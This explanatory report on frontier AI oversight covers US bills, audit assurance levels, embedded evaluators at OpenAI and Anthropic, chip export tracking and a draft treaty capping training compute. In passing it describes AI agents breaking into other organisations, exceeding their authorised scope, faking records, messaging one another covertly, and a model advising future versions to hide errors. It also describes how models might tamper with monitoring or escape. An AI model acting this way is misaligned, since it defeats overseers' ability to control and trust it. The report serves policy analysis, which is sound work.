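Voluntary promises have also been tried before. President Biden obtained safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and three years later AI agents from two signatories of the new accord were breaking into other organisations. A law might not have prevented that, but it could have given officials a right to information from inside the companies.

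### The next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than Democrats have. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces".

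The bill will also compete with other proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals ranging from liability for hacking by AI agents to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when those systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, though a takeover might leave nobody able to carry out the order. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

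Audits and incident reports have the best chance of becoming law, because members of both parties and at least two leading developers support some version of them. The power to halt a model also has some mainstream support, since it appears in both a Republican's bill and Anthropic's draft. Disagreement over preemption could still prevent a deal. Companies want preemption in return for accepting a federal law, and Trahan has already moved away from the version that Obernolte signed.

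Even if Trump signed the FRONTIER Act as early as June 2027, developers could wait until June 2028 to hire their first compliance auditors, and the verifiers who judge whether precautions are adequate could start later still. The Secretary could use the emergency power from the day of signing, but at first would have little information beyond what the companies chose to share.

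## Independent audits and government testing of AI companies

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and the companies in the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The effectiveness of these audits depends on how much a company lets the auditor see and whether anyone yet knows how to test what a model will do when it isn't being monitored.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for independent audits of AI companies. It defines an audit as rigorous outside checking of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and would probably get some of the auditing work.

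### Why the audit covers the whole company

An accurate audit of one product can still give a wrong picture of the company. A developer may also run research models, early versions for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than any customer gets. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". They want auditors to examine the whole company, including the models it uses only in-house. An audit of OpenAI's products alone would have missed most of what mattered in the Hugging Face breach, because nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

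Settings can also change after an audit, as when an engineer gives a model a new tool. Safe parts can combine into something unsafe, as when agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. A company may protect its public service well but leave the computers that store a model's weights exposed. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

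Auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of compute can reveal an undisclosed large training run, and interviews can show whether staff follow the written rules. Testing a model would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff might let a run continue after an alert, as they did in June.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also tamper with its successor long before either reaches a customer.

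Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out harms from society's growing dependence on AI, such as a gradual loss of skills. Their audits would therefore do little to prevent a slow takeover.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the scheme grades them by how much the auditor checks and how much it has to take on trust.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it may conclude |
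|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, which it can question but not open up; the model's written reasoning; selected documents | Nearly everything the company says about itself | It found no evidence of a given danger in the time it had |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of compute and past incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release procedure |
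| 3, high | Several years | Every model, including its weights; live monitoring; internal messages about safety; any member of staff it needs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| 4, very high | Continuous | As at level 3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried hard to evade them |

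Levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness, while levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch deliberate deception as well. Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of the time at level 1, which they recommend as a minimum for all frontier AI. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. In January 2026 they guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

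The rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels, so price alone is unlikely to keep the largest developers from being audited.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its model will not act outside its authorised scope, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

At level 1, the auditor can set the model tasks. It might leave the password to another machine in plain sight, ask the model to repair a program, and read the model's reasoning to see whether it considered using the password. If the model stays within its limits in all 1,000 runs, the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate of breaches is below 0.3 per cent. This is because a model that breaks its limits in a fraction p of runs has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of n clean runs in a row, which falls to 5 per cent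 when p is about 3/n. At a rate just below 0.3 per cent, a company that runs 30,000 agents could still have up to 90 breaches.

An auditor may report that it found no breach in three weeks of tests. But it has to rely on the company's word that staff use the same version of the AI that it tested, with the same permissions, and that the tests resemble the work staff do with it.

At level 2, the auditor can repeat the company's tests, confirm that the model it is testing is the one in use, read samples of the logs and interview staff. At OpenAI, it might have learned that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more frequent during an earlier training run, or heard about the June alert from someone who had seen it. But sampling is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If 1,200 of 30,000 agents have misbehaved, a random sample of 100 agents' records will miss them all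 less than 2 per cent of the time. If only ten have, it will miss them all about 97 per cent of the time. If the auditor finds no problems, it can conclude that the company's tests were sound and that the sampled records contained no breach.

At level 3, the auditor can follow every internal use of the model as it happens, and could report how often the model exceeded its permissions over two years and how quickly staff stopped it. The report would only be as accurate as the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues worry mainly that a company might interfere with the monitoring, but in a takeover the model itself might interfere. OpenAI's agents could have altered some records with the access they gained in July.

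Level 4 would make such tampering much harder because logs would reveal any alteration and several audit teams would work independently. The auditor could then say with great confidence that the model had stayed within its scope last year. But the developer's claim is about the future, when the model may have new tools or find an opportunity it has never had. A clean record supports the claim only if the model behaves the same way in new circumstances.

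The higher levels therefore reduce doubt about the company more than doubt about the model. Even at level 3, the authors list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques as a remaining uncertainty.

### Why intention is harder to test than ability

An auditor can show that a model can break into a computer by seeing it succeed once, but no number of clean runs can prove that it would never try. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents faked some records of their work.

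Better evidence about a model's intentions may come from its training and ordinary work. According to UA.News, OpenAI published an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An auditor who tested only the finished model might have missed this.

Reading a model's reasoning works only while the reasoning is legible and reflects what the model is doing. Examining a model's internals may eventually provide a better test, and Brundage and colleagues include research on this at level 3, but auditors can't yet read a model's goals directly from its internals.

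### The government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart test models before release, but neither can order a company to do anything. Brundage and colleagues write that a few government tests have included access to models' written reasoning and internal company documents, while most outside evaluators get only the access ordinary users have.

The American centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the first renaming hardly changed the centre's main task, which is to test whether models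 have dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

In May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards to test what the models can do without them. This access is good for testing ability, but it doesn't show how a model tends to behave inside the company.

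The American centre is small for this work. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the British institute, AISI. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times the centre's budget and more than three times its staff. Transformer also describes the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of the parent agency has filled in since.

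It has also stopped publishing its results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials told it to stop in June while they carried out the president's order on model reviews. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House completed its confidential framework for those reviews in August but gave no starting date.

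In November the centre still wasn't publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that closer ties to the White House will bring the centre more money and influence. The government can still use secret results to make decisions, but outsiders can't tell whether it ignored a warning.

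Some work with outside partners continues in public. In October, Scale AI published a test of AI risks in chemistry, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as the first from Scale's partnership with the centre. Like most government testing, it measures dangerous knowledge and provides little evidence of whether a model obeys its developer.

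### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access". An evaluator with such access could be present when a test goes wrong, as one did in July.

Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR access to its internal systems in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

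SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information would help attackers or competitors if made public, so outsiders should examine it and publish their conclusions.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. But those inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic decides how to respond.

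OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it names in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will investigate: whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
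- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's own alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will study models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

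Apollo can see relevant code, training data and the results of training runs, and can query unfinished models. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, though it has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable. Apollo may publish its conclusions and explain the limits of its access, but OpenAI can restrict how much of the evidence Apollo reveals.

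Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticises the arrangement in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the messaging service staff use. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

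In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and their questions but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems fair. On the scale Brundage and colleagues propose, Apollo's access to training records goes beyond level 1, but restricted interviews fall short of level 2. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to level 2. Neither approaches level 3, at which auditors could examine any system or decision.

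Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would seriously weaken an audit, because staff can point evaluators to problems they wouldn't have thought to look for.

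### Whether findings change anything

Outside testing has led AI companies to fix some problems in their systems. Brundage and colleagues report that developers addressed safety problems that AISI and CAISI found before release. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses that AISI discovered. OpenAI also says it has fixed some of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in its internal systems.

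There is much less evidence that outside findings have stopped a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable in June. CAISI had apparently tested a model days earlier, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. CAISI also played only a minor part in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

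Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A company could make the findings matter by promising, in the safety framework that California requires, to suspend any model if its evaluator reports a serious loss of control. California could then enforce the promise.

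### Who pays, and who checks the auditors

A few organisations do much of this work. METR is evaluating both OpenAI and Anthropic. It has examined the July breach at one and is investigating incidents at the other. If its methods miss a problem, that problem may go undetected at both companies. Training more evaluators would help, but many people with the right skills hold shares in the companies.

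Auditors can also have financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for an evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a company with which they have other significant business. The White House accord has no rule against this. It also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, though her own firm sells such audits and would benefit from accreditation rules.

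Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. These evaluators would take no fee from Anthropic but would still depend on it for access, which they might lose if they published an embarrassing report.

In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An auditor paid equally by the six companies in the accord, with no other clients, would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit. They also want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they examine. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

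They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board sets standards for the auditors of listed American companies, inspects their work and punishes bad practice.

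Its record is mixed. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they reviewed, though they choose many audits because these look risky. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because staff had used leaked information about the board's inspections to alter past audit work. Companies still pay their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing suffers from conflicts of interest and a focus on procedure, and that the public expects audits to guarantee more than they can.

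Those inspections did at least expose bad work. An AI board could do the same, and could make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. But financial auditors have detailed, agreed rules for company accounts, and no comparable criteria exist for a safe model. An AI board could punish an auditor for skipping a test or hiding a conflict of interest long before it could say which tests would show that a model will stay under control.

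## The United States' attempts to track AI chips

Chips are much easier to inspect than the models that run on them. A few companies make the chips, data centres hold thousands of them, and an official can count them without knowing what makes an AI safe. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips since 2022 and is now trying to track them after they leave the country. It monitors what American companies do with their own chips much less closely.

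### What makes compute governable

People can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern because it differs from these in four ways:

- It is detectable. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power.
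- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip or rent them time on it.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and work out how many operations they can perform.
- Its supply is concentrated. A handful of companies dominate several steps of production.

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and AMD is its main American rival. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips for both, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. No other company builds these machines. Tokyo Electron in Japan supplies other important tools, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors. A government that controls one of these steps can hold up all the later ones.

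Counting chips shows how large a project could be, but not whether the resulting model is safe. Sastry and colleagues also warn that small, specialised models can be dangerous, and that close monitoring could expose private data and give too much power to whoever runs it. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden tried to use compute to monitor AI training inside the United States. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also had to report how they protected the model against theft and what their safety tests had found. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

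In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order gave officials no power to stop a training run, and they depended on what companies told them. But the duty to report began when a company planned a run, much earlier than under most rules written since. California, New York and Illinois kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in their laws but don't require companies to announce a run before it starts.

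### Keeping chips from China

Export controls have a different purpose, which is to slow down a rival. The first rules on AI chips, in October 2022, were meant to hold back China's military modernisation. A year later the Commerce Department changed how it measured chips, because Nvidia had designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly but calculated almost as fast. It also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

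The most ambitious attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped exports to many countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) notes that the rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

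That December the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

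If the chips licensed for Tencent were all H200s, ran as one cluster and achieved 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the main American threshold for a frontier model, in about 20 days. A government that tracks every chip perfectly can therefore still fail to limit who can train such models if it licenses enough chips.

Companies in China could also rent chips in other countries. An interim rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 restricts this. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives companies from China, or from other countries under arms embargoes, access to more than a set amount of compute. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit equals the performance of about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. That is a strict limit, because 758 H100s running at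 their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in training, would need about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The seller must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, the department presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. A data centre that already serves such companies on a significant scale has 90 days to get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the legal authority for all these rules, because the department had earlier asked Congress for a new law on remote access.

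### The Megaspeed case

Several criminal cases suggest that chips have also reached China illegally. Prosecutors charged smuggling rings with trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted in March 2026 for allegedly diverting chips to Chinese buyers.

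Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, has been under investigation for more than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked the company to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. Commerce Department agents investigated suspected smuggling for months, and the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted officials. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

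Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has counted every one of its chips there. The allegation remains unproven. Investigators have spent over a year on the dispute, which is partly about where some machines are. A reliable record of their location could have settled that part quickly.

### How a location check works

An inspector can visit a data centre, but visits take time, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few staff to spare. Video tours cost less, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from a think tank, points out that a smuggler could stage one or generate it with AI. A third method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the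 procedure:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip.
2. The chip sends back a reply with a cryptographic signature that proves which chip it is.
3. The delay shows how far away the chip could be at most.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server contacts a chip and receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A server in Kuala Lumpur could accept that response time from a chip registered in the city. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

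A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. The smuggler could try to extract the chip's secret key and use it to reply from another machine in Malaysia, or could disconnect the chip. If the chip were disconnected, officials would at least know that it had stopped replying and where to send an inspector.

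The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that nobody has tested location checks at scale and that they could introduce new security weaknesses. China's internet regulator has also questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. In response to doubts about reliability, IAPS argues that a check doesn't have to be impossible to evade, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive.

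### Nvidia's own checks

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that customers can use the software to prove to government auditors which chips they have and where those chips are. The customer installs a program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

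Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the government licensed for Tencent alone. A smuggler who buys through a shell company has no reason to install it. The software would be more useful if every legitimate buyer had to run it, because unregistered chips would then stand out.

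Nvidia also has an interest in selling as many chips as possible, so its checks can't fully replace official ones. Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet his proposed location requirements. An industry association that includes Nvidia had called the same requirements untested and potentially unfeasible. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports Foster's account and says Nvidia did not confirm it.

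### The bills in the defence package

Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. The original text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location mechanism on each chip before export. The later version also accepts site inspections and sworn statements from companies. These are easier to falsify than a signal check, so how well the law works would depend largely on which method the department chooses. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend about $12 million up to 2031, which wouldn't pay for many inspectors.

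The AI OVERWATCH Act concerns chip exports that the government would knowingly allow. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the original version would have given Congress 30 days to review each proposed licence for China and other adversaries, as it does for arms sales. Congress could have blocked a licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The stricter revised bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, and anything comparable. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The revised bill would also restrict remote access, which could remove the legal doubt about the November rule.

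In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach both bills and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The MATCH Act would further restrict the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. Congress had not yet voted on the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stronger measure in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Sastry and colleagues discuss similar controls. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that the chips would remain useful for small jobs but be poorly suited to training a frontier model. A chip could also require approval from several parties before joining a large training run.

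Such controls could supply the authority to stop a run, which most current rules lack. But anyone who stole the keys could issue their own approvals, and a capable model might try to steal them. Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper, warned in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with Rob Wiblin from the time of GPT-4, that policymakers trust hardware too much. He preferred existing security methods and large cloud data centres where customers never touch the chips.

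### What Washington can see at home

Denying chips to China may indirectly help prevent a takeover. It limits how many developers could build a dangerous model, and a larger American lead might give companies time to test more carefully. They may not use that time, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another. In the long run, a country cut off from American chips has more reason to build its own, and the United States would then lose its control over the supply.

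These measures do nothing about a dangerous model that an American company trains in the United States. The November rule doesn't apply to data centres there, and the Chip Security Act covers only chips that leave the country.

Suppose a company in Texas runs 50,000 H100s for 100 days. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for a model trained on them to count as a frontier model under the state laws. Nvidia would know it had sold the chips, and the electricity supplier would notice the demand. If the company rented the chips, the cloud provider would know how many it used and for how long. Heim says providers can see only this much, because customers pay for privacy and encrypt their work. The provider couldn't easily tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering questions from millions of customers. If the company owned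 the data centre, no cloud provider would be involved.

No federal rule requires the company to tell the government about the training run. Officials could ask about it, and the company might answer. Officials might also test the model months later under a voluntary agreement. California would receive only the company's own summary of the risks from using the model internally. But if the company planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission soon after learning that the run would pass the EU's lower threshold. The Commission could therefore have a legal right to learn of an American training run before the US government did.

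Restoring the 2023 reporting duty would close that gap with little extra work, since companies already measure their compute. Officials would learn from a report of each large run which companies to watch and when. Such reports would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another in June, because a record of compute doesn't show what a model is doing. Officials would need people inside the company or access to its monitoring to see that.

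### Escaped models and cheaper training

Chip tracking would also do little against an escaped model. If the model copied itself to somebody else's data centre, every chip would still be in its registered location. If it rented compute through an American shell company, the November rule's checks might not catch it, because they screen for owners in China and other embargoed countries.

Heim thought data centres had a reasonable chance of noticing an intruder. He estimated that most run at 80 per cent of capacity or more, so a model that took a large share of the chips would slow customers' work and someone would complain. But he recalled that hackers who used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency learned to take only about 20 per cent of a machine's computing power. He wanted data centres to have a "big red off switch" that cuts power to the machines, because a sophisticated intruder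 might survive an attempt to shut it down through software.

He also thought control over chips would be temporary. He guessed that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, ordered more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months, and he suggested registering everyone who held more than 5,000. Those numbers are now out of date, as Tencent's licences for 150,000 chips show. A registry with the same cut-off would now cover many more owners. A higher cut-off would keep the registry manageable, but it would miss more projects as algorithmic progress reduces the compute they need.

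According to the summary published with the interview, it could take a decade or two before a home computer can train models that needed a supercomputer at the time of the interview. Heim and Wiblin thought the only lasting approach after that was for governments and large companies to use their more powerful AI systems to defend against everyone else's. Those systems might have to fight within microseconds, too fast for people to take part in the decisions. Heim was less sure of this than Wiblin and thought people might keep a larger role. If Wiblin is right, the defence would require people to hand AI some of the control they were trying to keep.

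## A proposed treaty to cap AI training, and whether it could be checked

A national law can't bind a developer in another country, and a company that slows down at home may lose to a rival abroad. An international agreement could solve both problems if its members could check that nobody was cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the MIRI team that favours a global halt, have drafted such an agreement, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to do it safely. They think learning how could take decades.

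### What the draft would ban

The rules for a new training run depend on its size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval before it starts, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.

The treaty would ban training above a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the treaty's limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using such models, but nobody could give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous and because they wanted a safety margin for algorithmic progress. A technical body could make exceptions for projects it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving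 cars.

For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to show inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both be in the data centre, and either side could refuse approval. The run could use only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that inspectors can enter. Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but the operator would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

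More unusually, the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to check, and it sets out measures against countries that don't join. Members would refuse to sell those countries AI chips or the machines that make them, and could impose sanctions. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The United States and China would run the agreement together at first, each with a veto.

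### How inspectors would check a declared run

Suppose a developer declares a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the inspectors want to know whether the chips really did that work. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and small differences in the hardware would make the results drift apart. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes checking samples instead:

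1. At random moments, each chip saves the part of the model in its memory and records a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that no other data would produce.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, the training data in order, and copies of the whole model at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors examine a random selection of chips for tampering, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript that explains them.
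4. They pick a few short stretches of the transcript and rerun only those.

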